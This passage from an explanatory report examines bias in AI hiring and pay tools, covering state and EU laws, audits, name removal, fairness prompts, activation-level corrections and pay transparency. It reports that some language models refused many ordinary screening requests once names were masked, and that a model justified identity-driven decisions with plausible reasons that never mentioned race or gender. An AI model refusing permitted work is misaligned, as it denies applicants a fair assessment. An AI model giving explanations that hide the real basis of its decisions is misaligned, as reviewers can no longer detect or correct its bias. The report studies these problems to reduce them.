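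| Connecticut | SB 5 bars employers from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim | In force since 1 October 2026, with detailed notices required from 1 October 2027 |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 replaces the state's 2024 AI law | Signed on 14 May 2026 |

Connecticut's law applies whenever a tool's output makes a real difference to what an employer decides about someone. This test is broader than New York City's, and the law could still apply to a tool when a recruiter makes the final decision. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection from liability.

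California also treats bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence. Employers there must keep data from automated decisions for four years, which could help applicants whose records would otherwise be gone. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many larger businesses to notify applicants before software replaces human judgement in a hiring decision.

Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The postcode ban is unusually relevant to social mobility because a postcode can reveal a family's income as well as its likely race. But the ban would not stop a model from using other signs of a poor background.

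Colorado's 2024 law, the most ambitious of these measures, would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Mills says the replacement keeps the duty of reasonable care, but that was the central duty of the original law, so this description may be out of date.

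### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements that apply whether or not anyone has proved discrimination. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide promotions and dismissals, or monitor performance. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor. The provider must manage risks, check its training and test data for possible bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, it can do this without an outside auditor.

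The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can request an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

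These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies and regulators more time to prepare but leaves applicants without the new protections for another 16 months.

EU discrimination law already protects job applicants whether a person or a program makes the decision, and data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow.

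### Arguments for and against audits and liability

The best argument for legal duties is that applicants cannot discover a biased hiring score on their own. Insurance Journal reports that experts partly blame the small number of lawsuits on applicants not knowing when employers use AI. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs use consumer-reporting law to address this, alleging that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure. A duty to disclose scores would help people who suspect bias but can't yet prove it.

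Liability also puts pressure on the companies best placed to fix a problem. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Few of them could examine its models, but Workday could correct an error for all of them at once.

The cost of audits is a reasonable objection to requiring them, especially for small employers, because an audit takes much of the same work for 50 applicants as for 50,000. Employers that use the same tool can save money by sharing an audit, but a shared audit pools their data and is more likely to miss a problem at one of them. If the rules make software too expensive, some employers may return to human screening, which could be more biased. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, recruiters gave women and underrepresented minorities lower scores than the AI did. Title VII applies to both kinds of screening, but New York City's audit law applies only to software.

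Separate audits for every job would avoid the pooling problem, but results for jobs with few applicants would be unreliable. Suppose 15 men and 15 women apply for a job, and a tool advances five of the men and three of the women. The impact ratio is 0.60, yet a difference of two people could easily be chance. An auditor could report jobs with many applicants separately and group smaller ones that use the same model and similar criteria. Paired audits would also help, because researchers can create as many test applications as they need. However, a tool can pass a paired audit and still have an adverse impact.

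Liability can also make bias harder to study. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. This may encourage companies to test honestly, since a bad result is less likely to end up in court. But it also lets a vendor say publicly that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. A company that wants credit for its tests under the Connecticut or California rules will usually have to reveal them, so companies with good results have the most reason to do so.

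## Remedies in the model, the hiring process and the setting of pay

An employer that finds bias in a hiring score or wage suggestion can change the model, the way recruiters use its output, or the company's way of setting pay. Changing the model is meant to stop equally qualified people from getting different outputs. The other two changes are meant to limit how much the bias that remains affects decisions and wages.

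### Removing names

The simplest change is to delete names before the model reads an application. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, using 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each paired in turn with 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 and gave women 0.16 points more on average. When a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, nearly all of this advantage disappeared.

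That result was almost guaranteed, because the men's and women's versions differed only in the names, and without them the model received the same text twice. The filter also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, those applicants would be rejected for no reason.

Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender other than names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they checked could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They inferred ethnicity mainly from the languages, and gender from the activities and hobbies. Across 18 models, Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest and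 Malay and Indian women lowest, and the gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Some of these details could be relevant to a job, since membership of a robotics club may suggest technical skill. But when the résumés differed only in a stated language that no job required, all four models tested still favoured the Chinese version most often.

An employer could delete the languages too. *Beyond the Name* tested this by listing only English for every candidate. From community work and interests alone, the models identified the intended background 76% of the time. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Yet minority candidates' scores differed from those of Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model can identify someone's background with almost no effect on the score. Tan and colleagues may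 have found larger gaps partly because one of their measures counted how often each group tied for the top score, which a single point can change.

How an employer asks a model to assess candidates may matter more than which details about them it hides. When *Beyond the Name* forced models to choose between two candidates, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the instructions allowed ties, most of the models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Employers that use models to compare applicants in pairs should therefore allow ties.

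Hiding names from human recruiters has had mixed results. In a French experiment, companies that volunteered received either anonymous or ordinary résumés at random. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the companies were less likely to hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous. The volunteers had already been hiring more minority candidates than other companies. Recruiters may also make allowances for a gap in employment when they can see a minority applicant's name. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* reviews trials in several countries and concludes that the method can make access to jobs more equal but cannot prevent all discrimination.

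The French result is a warning for employers that use language models. Many recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants, so hiding names would tend to lower those groups' selection rates. Individuals would be treated more equally, but diversity might not increase as an employer expected.

Blind screening can also change who applies. In an experiment with applicants who had taken a coding test, women were more willing to apply when recruiters could not see their gender. But a rejection then discouraged them more, perhaps because they could no longer blame it on discrimination.

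### Why fairness instructions failed

An employer can also leave the names in and tell the model to ignore them. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave this instruction in plain terms, and the advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments with simple prompts had more encouraging results.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four fairness instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One explicitly forbade discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. With a basic prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates between groups close to zero.

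Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The bias appeared even though the instructions stayed the same. With text about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main experiments was about 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Gao and colleagues found bias in the same direction in most newer models.

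Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the bias in the Meta test. The bias came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks gave the models text from Meta's careers page, which praises diversity. The bias was about as large after they deleted all the phrases about diversity, which suggests that the models weren't just following the company's apparent wishes. The bias also appeared with text from the software company Palantir and a job in Texas.

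A stricter standard could explain part of the change, because it puts more candidates near the borderline, where a small preference can decide the outcome. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the basic prompt and 40% with a realistic one. If its scores followed a bell curve, the same small preference would produce a gap about 1.8 times as large at the lower acceptance rate. The gap would then have grown from 2 points to less than 4, but it grew to 11, so the added details probably strengthened the preference itself, for reasons that are still unknown.

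These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less fragile, as the small biases in *Minimal But Conditional* suggest. Still, an employer can't assume that an instruction that worked in a vendor's test will work with its own job description.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Some combinations of these numbers vary with a concept such as gender, and researchers treat each combination as a direction. The correction has four steps:

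1. Run the model on example texts that differ in race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real application, move its activations to that midpoint, at every layer and every word.

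In symbols, if v is an activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the corrected activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if texts with Black names average 6 along the direction and texts with White names average 4, the midpoint is 5. Résumés that measure 6.3 and 3.8 would both move to 5. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers made the same correction for gender.

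In tests on four open models, the correction usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, which means the correction also worked on texts unlike the ones used to build it.

The correction worked even when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the correction removed most of that gap. The colleges also differ in other ways, but the correction's effect is useful evidence that the models were reacting to race. The correction also has an advantage over deleting names, because the employer doesn't have to find every clue to race in advance.

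The side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. With a realistic prompt, the correction also raised the share of candidates whom Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Removing bias can't fully explain this increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. If both groups had moved to a rate between their original ones, closing even a 12-point gap would have changed the average by at most 6 points. The correction seems to have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general, so an employer would have to reset its standard for acceptance.

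Most employers could not make this correction themselves, because it requires access to the model's internals. Companies that use a commercial chatbot would depend on its developer to make it. The study also covered only race and gender, not the penalties for age and disability found in other audits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which develops a more general method, warns that erasing a concept does not guarantee fairness. The concept may be mixed up with information that the task needs, and an incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

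### Human review

A human reviewer can correct a biased score only by disagreeing with it. In Wilson and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people followed a moderately biased model almost completely, so their review gave little protection against its bias.

The model's explanation may not help a reviewer detect bias. Karvonen and Marks gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names, describing a military veteran with long experience in IT. The model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, calling her skills transferable, but rejecting Todd Baker, citing a lack of modern technology experience. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. In 63 résumés where changing the identity changed the decision, the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation did not reliably reduce bias, and slightly increased it on average.

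Human review should work better if recruiters score applicants against written criteria before they see the model's score, then look again at the cases where the two disagree. Evidence from interviews supports using fixed criteria. In a 2022 review of research on personnel selection, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The benefit is less certain when recruiters read résumés alongside a model.

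The main drawback of reviewing rejected applications is the time it takes. At two minutes each, reading all 2,404 applications that an average pymetrics position received would take about 80 hours, while reading a random 100 of the rejected ones would take a little over three hours. A reviewer who reads only the applications the model recommends would never find a mistaken rejection. If 5% of the rejections were mistakes, the random sample would contain about five of them on average, and the chance of it containing none would be under 1%.

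### Lotteries and exploration

Some randomness could prevent the same applicant from losing everywhere. Suppose an employer has 100 interviews to offer. It gives 80 to the highest-scoring applicants and draws the other 20 at random from the next 60. Each person in the draw has a one in three chance. Someone who falls in that group at ten employers with the same model has a

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%

chance of getting no interview at all. If the employers simply interviewed the top 100, a person ranked 101st by the model would be rejected by all ten.

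The lottery wouldn't necessarily shrink the average callback gap, because a biased deduction could still push someone out of the top 80 or out of the draw. If similar numbers of applicants were near both borderlines, the gap would stay the same. The lottery also wouldn't help people ranked below the group in the draw. The employer would interview some people with slightly lower scores, but this matters little if scores near the cut-off are unreliable.

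An uncertainty bonus like Li and colleagues' is more selective than a lottery, since it favours the applicants about whom the employer has the most to learn. Theirs greatly raised the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. A lottery is easier to run and to explain to applicants, and its results provide a fair sample for checking the model.

### Different models at different employers

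If shared errors are the problem, employers could use different models. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, this left far fewer applicants without an interview than a single shared model did. It still left many more without one than random choices did, because models from different companies make similar mistakes.

The same similarity limits what an employer can gain by averaging several models. For k equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

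√[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k]

times the error of a single model. With Kim and colleagues' correlation of about 0.65, averaging five models lowers the error by only 15%. If the errors were independent, it would fall by 55%.

Employers would probably help applicants more by using different information than by using different brands of model. One employer could use a work sample, another a structured interview and a third a skills test, so that a person whose résumé reads badly would have other chances. But the evidence for either approach comes mostly from simulations, and each employer has little reason to choose a less accurate method for the benefit of the whole market. Using different models also can't remove a bias that they all share. All ten of Bone and colleagues' models preferred younger candidates, so an older applicant would gain little from employers switching among them.

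### Tracking outcomes

An employer can learn whether its model is right only by following people after the decision. Audit laws mostly require employers to compare selection rates, which don't show whether rejected candidates could have done the job. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) recommends both hiding signs of identity and monitoring each group's outcomes. In its tests of 20 models, deleting a line stating each candidate's gender lowered the share of choices that favoured women from 56.4% to only 54.1%. The candidates' names remained, so an employer that assumed the deletion had worked would have missed most of the bias.

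Employers can check a hiring model for bias by comparing how well people from different groups perform when they were hired with scores just above the cut-off. If 60% of the older employees in this range do well, but only 50% of the younger ones do, the model is probably underrating older applicants. This check works only if managers rate everyone fairly and the employer hires enough people from each group.

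The employer could interview a random sample of rejected applicants despite their low scores, or check later whether they found similar jobs elsewhere. This would be easier for a large company, because reliably detecting that a model wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 5% of another would require checking about 430 rejected people in each group. A vendor could combine results from several employers if it kept different kinds of jobs separate. Following people after a rejection raises privacy concerns, so the employer would need a lawful way to collect the information, such as asking applicants for consent.

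### How a posted range limits a biased suggestion

An employer that uses a model to suggest wages can avoid much of the bias by asking what the job is worth without describing the candidate. It can't control what applicants ask their own chatbots, but it can publish a pay range.

Suppose a chatbot advises a man to ask for $100,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $92,000. The employer then advertises the job at $95,000 to $105,000 and keeps to that range. The woman now has no reason to ask for less than $95,000, so the gap in requests falls from $8,000 to $5,000. If 40% of the gap in requests passes through to pay, the gap in pay falls from $3,200 to $2,000.

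If the employer had advertised $80,000 to $120,000, both suggestions would fit within it and the gap could stay the same. A wide range could even increase the gap if women place themselves lower in the range than men do, as they did on Hired. If women asked for a salary a quarter of the way up and men three quarters of the way up, the gap would be $5,000 in the narrow range and $20,000 in the wide one.

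### What pay transparency does to wages

In 2021 Colorado became the first US state to require employers to include expected pay in job advertisements. *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2022) estimates that posted salaries rose by about 3.6% as a result. That fits the idea that employers compete harder when applicants can compare offers. Advertisements don't record who gets the job, so this estimate can't show whether the pay gap between men and women changed.

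Rules that reveal pay inside a company can lower average wages. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, studied US state laws that protect workers' right to discuss their pay, and found that wages fell by about 2%. Wages fell because these laws make a raise for one person more expensive. If ten people do the same job, a $5,000 raise for one costs the employer $5,000 when pay is secret, but could cost $50,000 if the other nine find out and demand the same, so the employer bargains harder with everyone. The fall was smaller in occupations with more union members, where individual bargaining matters less.

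The evidence on whether pay transparency narrows the gender pay gap is also mixed. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, examined a Danish law that made larger firms report pay by gender. The pay gap shrank by about 2 percentage points, or 13%, mainly because men's wages grew more slowly. Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, found that a similar Austrian law had no detectable effect on men's or women's wages. The Austrian reports were internal and confidential, which may have put less pressure on employers. Baker, Halberstam and colleagues (2023), in *Pay Transparency and the Gender Gap*, found the largest effect, with the publication of individual salaries reducing the gap among Canadian university staff by 20% to 40%.

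A policy can therefore narrow a pay gap without raising women's pay. If a chatbot suggests that a woman ask for too little, a published pay range helps her more directly than a company report, because she sees the range before she names a figure.

### Salary-history bans

An employer that bases an offer on someone's previous salary carries an old pay gap into the new job. Many US states and cities now ban employers from asking applicants what they earned before. *Perpetuating Inequality* (Bessen, Meng and Denk, 2020) found that after such bans, pay for people who changed jobs rose by about 5% overall, 8% for women and 13% for Black workers. Employers also began to include pay in more of their job advertisements, which may explain some of the increase.

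Other research suggests smaller effects than these. Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, estimated that bans raised women's earnings relative to men's by about 1%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because this estimate covers workers in general, including those who stayed in the same job, whom a ban would hardly affect.

Applicants can undermine a ban on salary-history questions by volunteering their salaries. In an experiment with recruiters, Agan, Cowgill and Gee found that disclosing a higher salary led to a higher offer. Recruiters thought less of candidates who stayed silent, though they penalised silent women less than silent men. As more well-paid applicants disclose their salaries, recruiters think less of those who don't.

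Language models create another way around these laws. A worker may tell a chatbot what she earns now, and the chatbot may use that figure to suggest what salary to ask for. Her old salary can then affect her new one even if the employer never asks about it. Chatbots could reduce this effect by starting from the market range for the job and using current pay only to work out whether a move is worthwhile.

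### Current rules on pay

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, combines several of these measures. Employers must tell applicants the starting pay or range before negotiations and may not ask about their salary history. Workers can request the average pay of men and women who do equivalent work. Larger employers must report their gender pay gaps. They may have to review pay jointly with workers' representatives if the gap in any category of worker is at least 5% and they neither justify it nor correct it within six months.

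EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, but most missed the deadline. By mid-September, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so fully, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted parts of it. Spain followed with a decree that took effect on 19 November, according to Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026). In the other countries, many applicants still lack a practical right to see the pay range.

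US states have done less about software that sets pay. California's governor signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. They require human involvement in automated dismissals, add information about AI to layoff notices and restrict some surveillance (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), but none of them regulates how an algorithm sets wages. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who says there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management.

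Existing discrimination law still applies, and Illinois's ban on AI with a discriminatory effect covers the terms of employment, which include pay. But these laws don't stop companies from using software to pay two people differently for reasons unrelated to a protected group, such as an estimate of how little each will accept. Algorithmic pay-setting is already established in app-based work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026). A driver who gets a separate price for each trip has no posted salary range to compare it with.

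### Equal treatment or correction of past disadvantage

People who agree that a model is biased may still disagree about what it should do instead. Some think it should treat equally qualified individuals the same, whatever their group. Others think it should sometimes favour members of a group that has faced discrimination, so that past disadvantage doesn't continue. Rozado calls these goals individual fairness and group fairness.

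They can conflict even when a model is equally accurate for everyone. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 people in the first and 40 in the second who would do well in the job. In both groups, a model accepts 80% of the people who would do well and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and would do well | 48 | 32 |
| Accepted and would do badly | 8 | 12 |
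| Total accepted | 56 | 44 |
| Share of those accepted who would do well | 86% | 73% |

The model makes each type of error at the same rate in both groups, but the impact ratio is 0.79 and an accepted applicant from the second group is less likely to succeed than one from the first. The employer could equalise selection rates by accepting more people from the second group, but it would then have to use a lower standard for them. When the groups have different success rates, no adjustment can make all of these measures equal. Even a perfect model would accept 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second, an impact ratio of 0.67.

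Supporters of equal treatment argue that each decision affects a particular person. A man who loses a job to an equally qualified woman because of a correction may have gained nothing from past discrimination, and she may come from a richer family than he does. Lower standards for a group can also weaken its members' reason to train, as in Coate and Loury's model, and lead employers to keep expecting less of them. In the US, Title VII forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

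Supporters of correction reply that treating all résumés the same doesn't treat people equally. If biased employers kept someone out of good jobs for ten years, that person's résumé will look weaker, and a model that scores it "neutrally" repeats those employers' decisions. Employers may never discover the error, because they don't hire the people who would prove them wrong. The correction may also be needed only temporarily, as in Hu and Chen's model.

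The best argument against using group membership is that employers can correct the evidence without it. For example, they can replace years of experience with a work sample, or stop counting gaps in employment that are poor evidence of ability. This would help anyone whose résumé understates their skills. But a work sample also reflects past opportunities to learn, so it can't fully correct a disadvantage that has already affected someone's skills. Repairing that harm requires either better training before people apply or a deliberate preference when they do.

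The preferences in current language models are a poor form of correction by either standard. Nobody chose their size to match a past harm, and in Karvonen and Marks' experiments they changed depending on the text of a careers page. Many models also penalise older and disabled applicants, who already face discrimination from human employers. A society that wanted correction could decide openly whom to help, by how much and for how long, and then measure whether the help worked.

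If the goal is social mobility, a preference based on family background would be more precise than one based on race or gender. It could help a poor White man as well as a poor Black woman, and US federal employment law doesn't forbid employers from considering family income. But applicants would have to reveal sensitive information that employers can't easily check, and some would misreport it. The preference also wouldn't help a woman from a rich family whose chatbot told her to ask for too low a salary.
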